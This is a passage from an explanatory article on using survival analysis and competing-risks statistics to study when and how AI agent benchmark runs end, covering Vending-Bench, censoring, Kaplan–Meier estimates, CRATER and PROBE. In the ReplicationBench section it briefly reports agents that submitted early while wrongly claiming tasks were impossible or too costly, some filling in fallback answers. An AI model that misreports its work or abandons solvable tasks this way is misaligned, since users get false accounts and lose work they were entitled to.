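A rule based on simulated days can also miss a collapse, because simulated time moves forward when the agent uses a tool. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing the names of tools instead of calling them, and it made no working call for about 1,300 messages. The simulated date would barely have changed during those messages. To catch this failure, the analyst needs a limit on the number of messages without a working tool call.

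The newest version is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs. A run lasts one simulated year, but ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Agents are ranked by their final bank balance. The best agents now use tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the decline that Backlund and Petersson saw in 2025. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs. The older Grok 4.3 had averaged $35, less than the starting money. We can't tell from that average whether its businesses collapsed in the second month or lost money slowly all year.

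### Recoverable errors and uncertain dates

Basic survival analysis treats failure as an absorbing state, meaning one that a run never leaves. Lock-in is absorbing by definition, but a run can recover from an error. An analyst can still plot the time to the first error, but the curve will not end at the success rate. It did in the invented example because any failure there ended the run.

Of the 1,794 runs collected by Zhao and colleagues, 610 succeeded, but only 29% of those, or about 177, had no observable error. A survival curve for the first error would therefore end at about 10%, compared with a success rate of 34%. To describe what happens between an error and the outcome, the analyst needs a model with several states, like the earlier one in which a contaminated run could become clean again.

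The estimated risk of early failure also depends on which runs are counted. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, but the successful runs never made one. About 33% of all 1,794 runs had made a decisive error by step 7, so the survival function there is 0.67. Using only the failed runs would give 0.5 and overstate the early risk.

Often the analyst knows only that a failure happened between two times, as with the renaming of the account somewhere in the first 17 actions. This is interval-censoring. Suppose an evaluator tests an agent's program every ten steps, and it passes at step 10 and fails at step 20. If the failure is permanent, it happened after step 10 and no later than step 20, and the probability of that is

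Pr(10 < T ≤ 20) = S(10) − S(20)

With a constant hazard of 5% per step, the probability of surviving past step 10, S(10), is 0.599, and S(20) is 0.358. The probability of failing between those steps is S(10) − S(20), or 0.24. An analyst fitting a curve to the data would use this difference for a run that passed a test at step 10 and failed one at step 20. Recording the failure at step 20 instead would make failures look later than they were and create false spikes in the hazard at steps 10, 20 and 30.

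The calculation works only if the failure is permanent. If agents can repair their errors, an agent could make its first error at step 4, fix it at step 7, and pass the test at step 10, so the first error could lie anywhere in the first 20 steps. The failed test at step 20 also does not show that the run has failed permanently, because the agent may still fix the program at step 25.

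## How runs end, and how competing endings are counted

The step at which a run failed can be hard to identify, but a harness can log exactly when the run ended. An analyst also needs to know why it ended. If two agents both stop at turn 60 without a correct result, one may have submitted a wrong answer while the other ran out of tokens, and a larger token budget could have helped only the second.

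### Six endings

| Ending | What ends the run | How benchmarks usually score it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct submission | The agent | Success |
| Wrong submission | The agent | Failure |
| Giving up | The agent | Failure |
| Exhausted budget | The harness | Failure, with some exceptions |
| Crash | A fault in the model service, a tool or the harness | Failure, or the run starts again |
| Human stop | A person | Often no score at all |

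Benchmarks differ in which of these endings are possible. In *RestoreBench* (2026), agents try to repair a computer model of a power grid whose equations the software can no longer solve. The run ends as soon as a change works, so an agent cannot make a wrong submission. A change that doesn't work uses up one of the agent's ten attempts. The unsuccessful runs ended when the agent ran out of attempts or took more than 2,400 seconds.

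In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), by contrast, agents act in simulated environments and must report that they have finished, because the harness never does it for them. An agent that completes the task but carries on until its steps run out gets a failing score, labelled as a failure to report. The benchmark therefore also checks the state of the simulated world, to distinguish agents that couldn't do the task from agents that did it but never reported it. In *WorldLeague*, a set of 60 simulated robot tasks, Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) make declaring completion one of the goals on tasks that require it.

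An agent can also run out of budget and still answer correctly. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) describes a program that has 20 rounds to search stored records for evidence. If it uses them all, the harness assembles a result from whatever the program has found, which may be enough to answer the query. Between 0% and 4.7% of queries ended this way, depending on the benchmark.

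*Async-RBench* (2026) labels a run an incomplete stop when the main agent sends a response without calling any tool. The agent might have finished without using the command that ends the run, or asked a question that nobody was there to answer. The benchmark stores the reason for stopping separately from the score, so an analyst can check it later.

Human stops are rare in benchmarks but a regular part of everyday use, as Anthropic's figures for Claude Code showed. People interrupt an agent because it is going wrong, because they have changed their minds, or because they already have what they need, so a human stop is weak evidence about the agent unless someone records the reason.

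### Giving up and running out of budget

In January 2026, AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Singapore, the UK and several other countries published a joint test of agents, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). It reports how two openly released models, which it calls Model E and Model F, did on Cybench and Intercode, two collections of security puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. Each run usually had a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the agents had a tool for giving up.

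| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Failed Cybench runs that reached the token limit | about 81% | 19% |
| Intercode runs that reached the token limit | about 22% | about 4% |
| Failed runs that the agent abandoned, with the standard prompt | under 10% | about 40% |
| Runs with the same tool call three or more times in a row | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Runs in which the agent restated nearly the same reasoning | 55.3% | 3.6% |

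Model E tended to continue until the harness stopped it, while Model F often quit long before that. The rows can overlap because the count of abandoned runs includes some in which the agent only said it could not proceed.

Model E's runs mostly hit the token limit because they were already making no progress, so the 81% doesn't show that the model needed more tokens. When Seah and colleagues doubled the limit to 5 million, its success rate on Cybench hardly changed. They also counted how many of the successful runs would have fitted within smaller budgets, and found that both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might make better use of the extra tokens.

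The recorded ending can also misrepresent what the agent was trying to do. In one transcript, an agent said at turn 71 that it was giving up because the system was not responding to its tool calls, and it repeated this word for word at turn 72. If the loop had continued until the token limit, the log would have shown an exhausted budget even though the agent was trying to quit.

Giving up is sometimes a reasonable response to a broken test. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files and failed connections, in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode runs and 13% of Model E's. One task told the agent to use encrypt.txt when the file was actually named encrypt.py, which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Most of the affected tasks could still be solved another way, so the faults don't fully excuse the agents.

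More recent models differ just as much in how their runs end. In *Mind2Act World*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 900 attempts each at simulated robot tasks, with up to 150 decisions per attempt. Gemini-4-Argon stopped on its own in 829 attempts and used about 33 decisions on average. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stopped on its own in 385, ran out of decisions in 286, and reached a separate limit on the physics simulation in 94.

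GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the three, succeeded in 34.6% of its attempts. It stopped voluntarily in 460 attempts and had completed the task in only one of them. The other 459 stops made up 77.9% of its failures, and in 264 of them it had used no more than 100 of its 150 decisions. It often stopped after the software that plans the robot's movements had rejected the positions it asked for. Huang and colleagues point out that more decisions would help in such cases only if the agent used them for a retry that worked. An agent may also stop either because it is stuck or because it wrongly thinks the task is done, and their count of voluntary stops combines the two.

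Giving up can also be hard to distinguish from submitting a wrong answer. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could reproduce results from astrophysics papers within six hours. The median run lasted from 2 minutes for o4-mini to 40 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents often submitted early and wrongly claimed that a task was impossible or needed too much computing power, and some filled in a fallback answer. A log would record these runs as submissions, although the agents had in effect given up.

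Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average score (22%) and o4-mini the lowest (14%), so persistence may have helped. But it doesn't fully explain the scores, since o3 scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 (16% versus 15%) even though its median run was shorter (5 minutes versus 18).

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested how agents respond to faulty tools. They introduced faults such as timeouts and renamed fields into the tools for 1,106 tasks, but kept every task solvable. Twelve models attempted the tasks, and the best solved 51.3%. In 48.6% of the failed runs, the agent kept making tool calls without recovering. Another 26.7% were what the study calls early abandonment, a category that also includes runs that returned an invalid answer. In the remaining failed runs, the agent used too few of the tools, or used them and still reached a wrong answer.

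These shares depend partly on the thresholds Tian and colleagues chose. They used medians, such as three tool calls after the first error, so "early" means early compared with other runs in the study, and rarely means immediately. For every model, fewer than 12% of runs ended directly after the first failed tool call. Models usually tried the same tool again.

They also tested whether agents needed more time or better information. On a sample of 200 tasks, ten extra rounds after a failure raised the success rates of five models by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while a short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised them by 25.5 to 35.5 points. As in the government test, most of the agents that carried on without success had not worked out what was wrong.

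In other studies, few runs reach the time limit. In *Morpheus.AI*, Chandratre, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave agents four hours per run to read biology papers and build computer simulations of living tissue. Only 4 of 225 runs with GPT-6.1 Sol reached the limit, and none of 375 with the smaller GPT-6 Luna did. The median run took 70 minutes with Sol and 44 with Luna. To prevent unfinished work, the harness let agents check how much time they had left and blocked new simulations in the last ten minutes.

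The agents chose to stop sooner when they could not run their simulations. With GPT-6.1 Sol, agents that could run them worked for an average of 105 to 110 minutes, depending on their other tools. Agents that could only write the model file stopped after 58 minutes. Chandratre and colleagues suggest that these agents stopped early because they had no results to revise their work against.

### Crashes that look like answers

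A crash can leave a run looking as if the agent had submitted an answer. Wang and colleagues noticed this while reading failed runs from Who&When. Of the 184 runs in that collection, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs the others. In several of these runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the orchestrator crashed, and the script running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

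A text search of the raw logs found the crash in 26 of the 58 runs, or 45%, and 25 of those ended with such an answer. The search didn't find the crash in any of the other 126 runs, which came from automatically assembled teams. The people who labelled the collection had blamed the orchestrator in 4 of the 25 runs and a different agent, usually the one that browses the web, in the other 21.

Who&When contains only failures, and the crash affected a single system, so the 45% is not an estimate of how often agents crash. But it shows that leaving out a category can badly distort the others. An analyst who sorted these runs only into right and wrong answers would count 25 wrong submissions at the last step, and might conclude that Magentic-One tends to finish with a bad answer. Wang and colleagues read 95 failed runs in full and counted 72 that ended with a wrong output and 23 that ended with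 no answer to the task. That split alone doesn't show which of the outputs came from an agent.

One way to handle a crashed run is to run the task again. Chandratre and colleagues did this for infrastructure failures, such as an exhausted service quota, but counted timeouts and broken model files as real outcomes. Rerunning is harmless if the crash has nothing to do with the work, but a content filter reacts to the text of the run. If only some approaches to a question trigger the filter, repeating the task until a run gets through will leave only the approaches that the filter allows. It is safer to count these crashes as a separate type of ending.

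### One hazard for each ending

Statisticians call endings like these competing outcomes, or competing risks. The first to occur in a run rules out the rest. For example, if an agent submits a wrong answer, we can't observe whether it would have submitted a correct one ten turns later.

To handle this, let T be the step at which a run ends, instead of the step at which it fails, and give each ending its own hazard. The cause-specific hazard of a correct submission is the probability that a run ends at step t with a correct submission, given that it was still going when the step began:

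h_correct(t) = Pr(T = t and the submission is correct | T ≥ t)

The hazard of a wrong submission has the same form. If these are the only two endings, their hazards add up to the overall hazard of ending, and S(t) is the share of runs still unfinished after step t.

The cumulative incidence of correct submissions, F_correct(t), is the probability that a run has ended with a correct submission by step t. A run must first still be going and then submit a correct answer, so each step contributes the product of those two probabilities:

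F_correct(t) = S(0) × h_correct(1) + S(1) × h_correct(2) + … + S(t − 1) × h_correct(t)

At every step the shares account for all the runs:

F_correct(t) + F_wrong(t) + S(t) = 1

In continuous time, the sum becomes an integral, and S(t) is exp(−(H_correct(t) + H_wrong(t))), where each H is a cumulative hazard. Giving up, crashes and human stops can be added in the same way, each with its own hazard and cumulative incidence.

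The cumulative incidence of correct submissions depends on every hazard, because S, the probability that a run is still going, depends on all of them. If an agent starts submitting wrong answers sooner, it will submit fewer correct ones even if h_correct stays the same, because fewer runs will last long enough to reach a correct answer.

### When more success means lower accuracy

Suppose 100 runs begin, and each can end only with a correct or a wrong submission. The numbers are invented.

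| Budget (turns) | New correct | New wrong | Total correct | Total wrong | Unfinished | Accuracy among finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 4 | 36 | 4 | 60 | 90% |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 51 | 13 | 36 | 80% |
| 30 | 6 | 12 | 57 | 25 | 18 | 70% |
| 40 | 1 | 8 | 58 | 33 | 9 | 64% |

At the start of the second block of ten turns, 60 runs are still going, and 15 of them submit a correct answer during the block, so the hazard for the block is 25%. The cumulative incidence rises from 0.36 to 0.36 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.51.

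As the budget grows from 10 turns to 40, total success rises from 36% to 58%, while accuracy among finished runs falls from 90% to 64%. Total success cannot fall as the budget grows, because correct submissions still count. Accuracy among finished runs falls whenever the newly finished runs are less accurate than the earlier ones. In the second block, 15 of the 24 new submissions are correct (62.5%), well below the 90% accuracy at 10 turns.

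Accuracy falls as the budget grows because the easy tasks finish first. Longer runs don't make the agent worse, since every run here is identical up to the point where a shorter budget would have cut it off. The best budget depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If wrong answers do no harm and extra turns have no drawback, 40 turns is best. If each wrong answer cancels out one correct answer, the net scores for the four budgets are 32, 38, 32 and 25, and the agent should stop at 20 turns.

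A common mistake is to calculate the chance of a correct submission from its own hazard alone, treating runs that end in a wrong submission as if we had only stopped observing them. The hazards of a correct submission in the four blocks are 36%, 25%, 16.7% and 5.6%, so this method gives 1 − 0.64 × 0.75 × 0.833 × 0.944, or 62%, but the true figure is 58%. For wrong submissions, it gives 70% instead of 33%. The two estimates add up to 132% because each assumes that runs which have already ended one way could still end the other way.

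### CRATER: right, wrong or unfinished

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, apply this method to language models under a token budget. They use their model, CRATER (Competing Risks Analysis of Token Expenditure in Reasoning), to study single responses to competition maths questions, not tool-using agents. Time is therefore measured in tokens within one answer, and there are no tool failures.

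One question asks for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. In one response, the model Qwen3-8B found it after 1,478 tokens. In another, it made an arithmetic slip, ruled out 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it was still testing small primes when it reached the 4,096-token limit. CRATER treats the third response as right-censored rather than wrong.

The data cover 2,787 questions from the MATH collection. Ten models each answered every question ten times, giving 278,700 responses, and 3.4% of them reached the limit. CRATER estimates two hazards for each question and model, one for finishing correctly and one for finishing incorrectly. Each hazard depends on the content of the question, which another language model converts into numbers, and on how many tokens the response has used so far. Jiang and colleagues fitted CRATER to 1,400 of the questions and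 tested it on the other 1,387.

For all ten models, the hazard of a correct answer rises early and then declines. For the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and for Gemma4-31B, the hazard of a wrong answer eventually exceeds it, as in the last two blocks of the invented example. Agents may show a similar pattern. In the government test, successful runs with the standard prompt averaged 28 messages and failed runs averaged 133. This comparison is only suggestive, since many of the failed runs were long because they continued to the token limit.

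Jiang and colleagues then used CRATER to save money. Before a model sees a question, CRATER predicts each model's chance of answering correctly within each of eight token limits and how many tokens it will use. A routing rule then picks a model and a limit. They compared this with sending every question to Gemma4-31B, the most accurate of the ten models, with the full 4,096 tokens.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished | Cost saving |
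|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Gemma4-31B | 97.30% | 2.38% | 0.32% | – |
| Fixed mix that ignores the question | 96.42% | 2.58% | 1.00% | 20.38% |
| Prediction from similar questions | 96.41% | 2.12% | 1.47% | 43.95% |
| CRATER | 96.42% | 2.46% | 1.12% | 53.39% |

CRATER cut the cost by 53.39%, while the share of correct answers fell from 97.30% to 96.42%. Nearly all of that loss came from unfinished responses, which rose by 0.80 points, while wrong answers rose by 0.08 points. Whether the saving justifies the loss depends on the user, who can see that an answer is missing and send the question to another model, but may not notice a wrong answer.

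The saving is based on hypothetical prices that mostly reflect each model's size, and it shrinks when prices depend less on size. Much of it is also available without a competing-risks model. Looking up how the models did on similar questions saves 44%, and CRATER costs about 17% less than that lookup method. Most of the chosen options kept the full 4,096-token limit, so the saving came mainly from using cheaper models, and the results are weak evidence about the value of choosing a token budget.

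Extending the analysis from single responses to agents would require a separate hazard for each way a run can end, as well as a different time scale. Every unfinished response in the MATH data had reached the same limit, but an agent's run can also end because the agent gave up, a service failed or a person stepped in. Some of these hazards will be hard to estimate, either because the endings are rare or because nobody labelled them, as with the content-filter crashes.

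### Few wrong answers, or slow ones

An agent can have a low rate of wrong submissions because it is careful or because it hadn't submitted much by the time its budget ran out. Two models in the CRATER study show the difference. Each gave 13,870 responses to the test questions.

| | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12,235 (88.2%) | 13,496 (97.3%) |
| Wrong | 285 (2.1%) | 330 (2.4%) |
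| Unfinished at 4,096 tokens | 1,350 (9.7%) | 44 (0.3%) |
| Accuracy among finished responses | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| Average tokens | 1,229 | 595 |

Qwen3.5 9B gave fewer wrong answers than Gemma4-31B and was slightly more accurate when it finished, but it was about four times as likely to leave the user without a correct answer. We don't know how its 1,350 unfinished responses would have turned out. If 46 of them (3.4%) had ended in wrong answers, it would have had more wrong answers than Gemma4-31B, which had 330.

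Qwen2.5 14B left only 23 responses unfinished but gave 3,041 wrong answers, so wrong answers made up more than 99% of its failures, compared with 17% for Qwen3.5 9B. A user could deal with most of Qwen3.5 9B's failures by raising the limit or trying another model, but somebody would have to check Qwen2.5 14B's answers to find most of its failures.

An agent can have a lower wrong rate than an equally accurate one just because it is slower. Suppose 80% of each agent's submissions are correct at any point in the run, and the hazards are constant. The fast agent submits in 90% of its runs by the end of the budget, so 72% of its runs are correct, 18% are wrong and 10% are unfinished. The slow agent has half the hazard for each ending, which makes its unfinished share the square root of 0.10, or about 32%. That leaves 55% correct and 14% wrong, so its wrong rate is four points lower. With twice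 the budget, it would reach the same 72% correct and 18% wrong as the fast agent.

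## Runs stopped before their outcome is known

When a harness stops a run at step 50, the log records when and why the run ended, but not whether the agent would have succeeded at step 60. An analyst can count the run as a failure or treat it as right-censored, and the right choice depends on the question the analysis is meant to answer.

### Whether the budget is part of the task

If the budget is part of the task, a run that uses it up before finishing has failed. For example, a company that needs a report by noon gains nothing from one finished at one o'clock. If the question is what the agent would do with more time, the run is censored because its outcome is unknown.

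One argument for counting these runs as failures is that working within a limit is a skill. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn their abilities into efficient programs that handle large workloads. Each run had a limit of 5 million tokens, and the harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs when they reached it. Repeats of those 21 runs showed that poor budget tracking explained only some of the weak results. One agent treated its workload as 49 items when it held millions. It submitted 49 answers and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

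The argument for censoring is that evaluators often set budgets to save money, and the results depend on the budget they choose. *SceneActBench* (2026) scored agents working on 3D scenes at step caps from 10 to 150. Overall scores rose by 12 to 28 points across that range, and the ranking of the agents changed as the cap increased. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), a test of tool use under fixed budgets, found that most failed runs ended at a harness limit. It recommends publishing every success score with the budget, the share of runs cut off, and the limit that stopped them.

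On some benchmarks, it hardly matters how stopped runs are counted. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, only 8.6% of failed runs had used up their budget, and none of the failed runs by Claude Opus 5.5 had. It can also matter at one budget but not at another. *EpiBench* (2026) gave research agents 5, 10 or 15 tool calls. Going from 5 to 10 raised success rates and sharply cut the number of runs that hit the cap, while going from 10 to 15 changed little. Many of the runs stopped at 5 calls would therefore have succeeded given 5 more, but few of those stopped at 10 would have.

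Censoring methods also assume that the limit only hides the rest of the run and does not change how the agent works. *SceneActBench* applied its smaller caps after the fact, to checkpoints from longer runs, so an agent that knew it had ten steps might have skipped its preparations and scored higher. The assumption is also doubtful when the harness tells agents how much time is left, as Chandratre and colleagues' did. If an agent rushes as the limit approaches, its run will differ from the first part of a longer one.

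### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, is the standard way to draw a survival curve from censored data. It counts each run as at risk for as long as it was observed.

Suppose an agent has to keep a simulated server working for 50 steps. Any failure ends the run, and no run can succeed before step 50. Out of ten runs, three fail, at steps 10, 20 and 40. Outages at the model provider cut off three more, one at step 15 and two at step 30. The other four reach step 50.

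| Step | Event | Runs at risk | Share that survive | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 failure | 10 | 9/10 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 1 outage | 9 | – | 0.9 |
| 20 | 1 failure | 8 | 7/8 | 0.7875 |
| 30 | 2 outages | 7 | – | 0.7875 |
| 40 | 1 failure | 5 | 4/5 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 4 runs reach the end | 4 | – | 0.63 |

The survival curve is still the product of 1 − h(t) over the steps, where the hazard h(t) is estimated as d/n if d of the n runs at risk fail at step t. When an outage stops a run, the curve does not drop, but n is smaller for later steps, so each later failure lowers the curve by more.

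There are three simpler ways to handle the outages, and all of them give a different answer:

| Treatment of the three outages | Calculation | Survival to step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4/10 | 0.40 |
| Drop them | 4/7 | 0.57 |
| Kaplan–Meier | 0.9 × 7/8 × 4/5 | 0.63 |
| Count them as survivors | 7/10 | 0.70 |

Dropping the runs that outages stopped gives too low a figure because it discards the steps they completed. The two runs stopped at step 30 had already passed steps 10 and 20, where other runs failed.

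Ten runs can't settle much. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), in which agents choose between eating a marshmallow and waiting for a larger reward, uses Greenwood's formula to put confidence intervals around its curves. For the ten server runs, the formula gives a standard error of

0.63 × √(1/(10 × 9) + 1/(8 × 7) + 1/(5 × 4)) = 0.18

and a 95% interval from about 0.28 to 0.98, which contains all four answers. With 1,000 runs in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 0.60 to 0.66 and exclude the other three. More data reduces the noise but does not correct a wrong treatment of the outages.

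The curve can also be reduced to an average, the restricted mean survival time, which is the area under the curve up to a chosen step. Bogdanov and colleagues report it for their 20-step test. For the server runs, it is 10 × 1 + 10 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.7875 + 10 × 0.63, or about 41 of the 50 steps.

In that 20-step test, the only censored runs were those that lasted to step 20, so the Kaplan–Meier curve is just the share of runs still going at each step. The curve differs from that simple share only when runs are censored at different times.

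### When stopped runs differ from the rest

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, like the methods used for patients who drop out of trials, assumes that among runs that have reached the same step, whether a run stops is independent of whether it would have failed later. Censoring is informative when it violates this assumption in a way the recorded data do not explain. How well the assumption holds depends on what stopped the run.

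A fixed step cap satisfies the independence condition. The evaluator sets the cap in advance, so reaching it shows only that a run was still going, which is called administrative censoring. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) treat capped runs this way in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, their study of how well agents predict their own success. Capped runs can still be very different from completed ones. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, their completed runs took 9.9 steps on average, while the capped runs all took 30 and probably involved harder tasks. This difference does not violate independence, which is about how stopped runs compare with runs still going at the same step.

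A cap counts as administrative censoring only when survival is measured in the same unit as the cap. Suppose a harness allows a million tokens but the analyst plots survival by step. An agent that is stuck and keeps printing long error logs might use up its tokens by step 20, while a run that is going well lasts until step 60. The token cap would then remove troubled runs early, and the survival curve would be too high.

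A monitor that stops runs because they look likely to fail breaks the assumption, and the error in estimated survival grows with the monitor's accuracy. If a monitor rather than an outage had stopped the three server runs, and all three would otherwise have failed, the true survival would be 0.40, not the estimated 0.63.

Stops caused by malformed output may also be related to how the run was going, since a struggling agent may be more likely to produce such output. Of the 500 WebShop runs, 192 ended because the harness could not read what the agent wrote. Raghu and colleagues treat these stops as informative and exclude the runs, which leaves 163 completed and 145 capped runs. This avoids treating the 192 as random interruptions, but results from the remaining 308 apply only to cases where the agent kept to the required format. To someone who wants to use the agent, the 192 runs are failures.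 The marshmallow benchmark excludes individual malformed steps under rules fixed beforehand, which stops analysts from choosing rules to suit the results but does not make the missing steps random.

A logged "server error" may have started with the model rather than with an outage. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents arithmetic word problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value in 15% of calls. With Mistral-Large-3, 340 of 1,000 runs ended in a server error. In 322 of those, the model had replied in prose when the harness required a tool call.

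Adeniji and colleagues report 87% accuracy on the 660 Mistral runs that completed. They point out that 94% of the errors came before the calculator had returned anything, so those errors can't have depended on its wrong values, but they could still have depended on the question. Accuracy over all 1,000 runs would have been 57% if the 340 that didn't complete had all failed, and 91% if they had all succeeded.

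The gap was just as large for gpt-oss-20b on a chemistry task, where the server often mishandled requests for several lookups in one turn. The model scored 52% with the affected runs counted as failures and 97% with them excluded. Questions that need several lookups may well be harder, so excluding them could make the 97% too high.

Runs that users interrupt are the hardest case. Users stop both failing and successful runs, so without a record of their reasons, an analyst can't tell whether the curve is too high or too low.

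When the assumption is in doubt, the extreme treatments still give limits that don't depend on why runs stopped. The share of the ten server runs that survived to step 50 lies between 0.40 and 0.70, whatever would have happened to the three that were interrupted. The range is wide because three of the ten outcomes are unknown.

### Weighting the runs that were seen to the end

If stopping depends on something the analyst has recorded, weighting the runs can correct for it. Suppose an evaluator has 100 runs on easy tasks and 100 on hard ones, and none of the hard runs has finished by step 20. To save money, she continues only 25 of the hard runs past that step, chosen at random, but lets every easy run finish. Of the 100 easy runs, 80 succeed, and of the 25 hard runs, 5 do.

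| | Runs started | Runs finished | Successes | Chance of finishing | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 100 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Hard | 100 | 25 | 5 | 0.25 | 4 | 20 |

Among finished runs, the success rate is 85/125, or 68%. But only one in four hard runs finished, so each finished hard run should count four times. The weighted rate is (80 + 20)/200, or 50%, which is the best estimate of the success rate if all 200 runs had finished.

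This is inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting. If G is the probability that a run is still under observation when its outcome occurs, each run with an observed outcome gets a weight of 1/G. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is the special case in which every run has the same G at a given step. In the server example, the chance of avoiding the outages is 8/9 at step 15 and 5/7 at step 30, or 0.635 overall. Each of the four runs that reached step 50 therefore counts as 1/0.635 = 1.575 runs, and the estimate is 4 × 1.575 / 10 = 0.63, the same as before.

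Weighting requires, first, that the recorded data explain why runs were stopped. If the evaluator had chosen the 25 hard runs because they looked promising, without recording that reason, the weighted figure would be too high. Second, every kind of run must have some chance of being seen to the end, a condition called positivity. If she had stopped every hard run, G would be zero and there would be nothing to weight. A very small G is nearly as bad, because at 1% a single run that succeeds by luck counts as 100 successes.

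To make a monitor's stops usable under these requirements, the harness can log the monitor's score for each run, let a random tenth of the flagged runs continue, and give each of those a weight of ten. Stopping every run above a threshold saves more money but leaves no evidence about whether those runs would have failed.

### Successes that never come

A server that runs long enough will eventually fail, but an agent may never succeed at a task, however long it tries. Its time to success is then infinite.

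If an agent can never solve 40% of the tasks, the curve showing the share not yet solved levels off at 0.40. The average time to success is infinite, because the tasks it never solves have infinite times. The median is still finite, but it would be infinite too if more than half of the tasks were beyond the agent. An analyst can instead report the share solved within a stated budget, or the average time with each time capped at a fixed limit.

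When runs stop at a cap, the data don't show whether an unfinished run would have succeeded later. Suppose two agents are capped at step 50, and each has solved 60% of its tasks, at exactly the same steps. Their data are identical, even if one would solve the rest by step 60 and the other would never solve any more. Kaplan–Meier can't estimate success after the cap because no runs remain at risk, and weighting fails because the chance of observing a run beyond the cap is zero.

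A fitted curve can be extended past the cap, but the extension depends on the shape assumed for the curve. The server runs had a survival of 0.63 at step 50. If the average risk stayed the same for another 50 steps, survival at step 100 would be 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.40. If runs that lasted 50 steps never failed afterwards, survival would still be 0.63. The ten runs provide no evidence for one figure over the other. Only running some tasks for longer can settle this, as Seah and colleagues did when they doubled a token limit.

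### PROBE: predicting how long a task will take

Weights can also help predict how long an agent will need. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) present PROBE (PRedictive Bounds for Online Budget Efficiency), a method for tasks that arrive one at a time. Before each task, PROBE gives an upper bound on the number of steps the agent will need to succeed. The aim is for a chosen share of the bounds, such as 90%, to hold, because bounds that are too low mislead people. The bounds must also be low enough to be useful.

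An evaluator may have to run the agent for 100 steps to learn whether a bound of 100 steps held, but the budget might allow an average of only 15 steps per task. PROBE therefore runs a random selection of tasks up to their bounds and skips the others. PROBE sets the selection probabilities, so G is known exactly and the stopping is independent of the outcome by design.

If a task had a 25% chance of being run and its bound turns out too low, PROBE counts the miss as four. It raises later bounds when the miss rate is above the target and lowers them when the rate is below it.

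Large weights make this feedback noisy, because most tasks contribute nothing and a few contribute a lot. To reduce the noise, PROBE uses a model's guess of how likely each bound is to fail. Suppose the guess is 10% for a task with a 25% chance of being run. If PROBE skips the task, it records 0.1 misses. If it runs the task, it subtracts 0.3 from the weighted result. These adjustments cancel on average, since 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25 × 0.3, so a bad guess adds noise without biasing the feedback.

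Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on records of agents fixing software issues. They used a 90% target and an average budget of 15 steps per task, and ran ten repetitions of 1,000 tasks.

| Method | Bounds that held | Average bound (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw predictions, no correction | 81.7% | 80 |
| Weights, skipped tasks also penalised | 97.4% | 258 |
| Weights, no penalty | 84.2% | 85 |
| PROBE | 89.5% | 113 |

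PROBE came closest to the target. The 258-step bounds in the second row, the study's main comparison, come largely from a penalty that Lotan and colleagues added, which counts each skipped task as a miss. They added it because plain weighting fell short of 90%. Plain weighting is unbiased in theory, but the software limits how far a single update can move the bounds, which cuts off the large corrections that follow a rare, heavily weighted miss.

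The test shows less about time to success than the study's framing suggests. In the software data, time is measured as the number of entries in the agent's log, whether or not the agent fixed the issue. Every run therefore has a finite time, and Lotan and colleagues removed the roughly 1% with more than 300 entries. If the test used actual times to success, the time would be infinite for any task the agent could never solve. If more than 10% of the tasks were like this, no set of finite bounds could hold 90% of the time. A second test, on medical searches, uses the number of relevant documents as its time. Only the third, in which one model helps another follow instructions, measures the time to an actual success.

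Lotan and colleagues also prove a minimum for the share of bounds that hold on average across all tasks, but it can be far below the target. One term in the proof depends on the smallest chance any task has of being run. If that chance is 10%, this term alone lowers the guaranteed share by about 25 percentage points after 1,000 tasks, at 95% confidence. The measured 89.5% is much better evidence than the proof that the method works.

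PROBE could also help when users interrupt runs. Lotan and colleagues suggest that a company could continue a random sample of interrupted runs in a sandbox, where they can't affect anyone's work. The users' reasons for stopping would not matter, because the company's random choice would determine which outcomes it sees. They have not tested this, since their experiments include no user activity. A sandboxed run would also lack any help the user might have given later.

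### The Trajectory Proper Score and its shortcut

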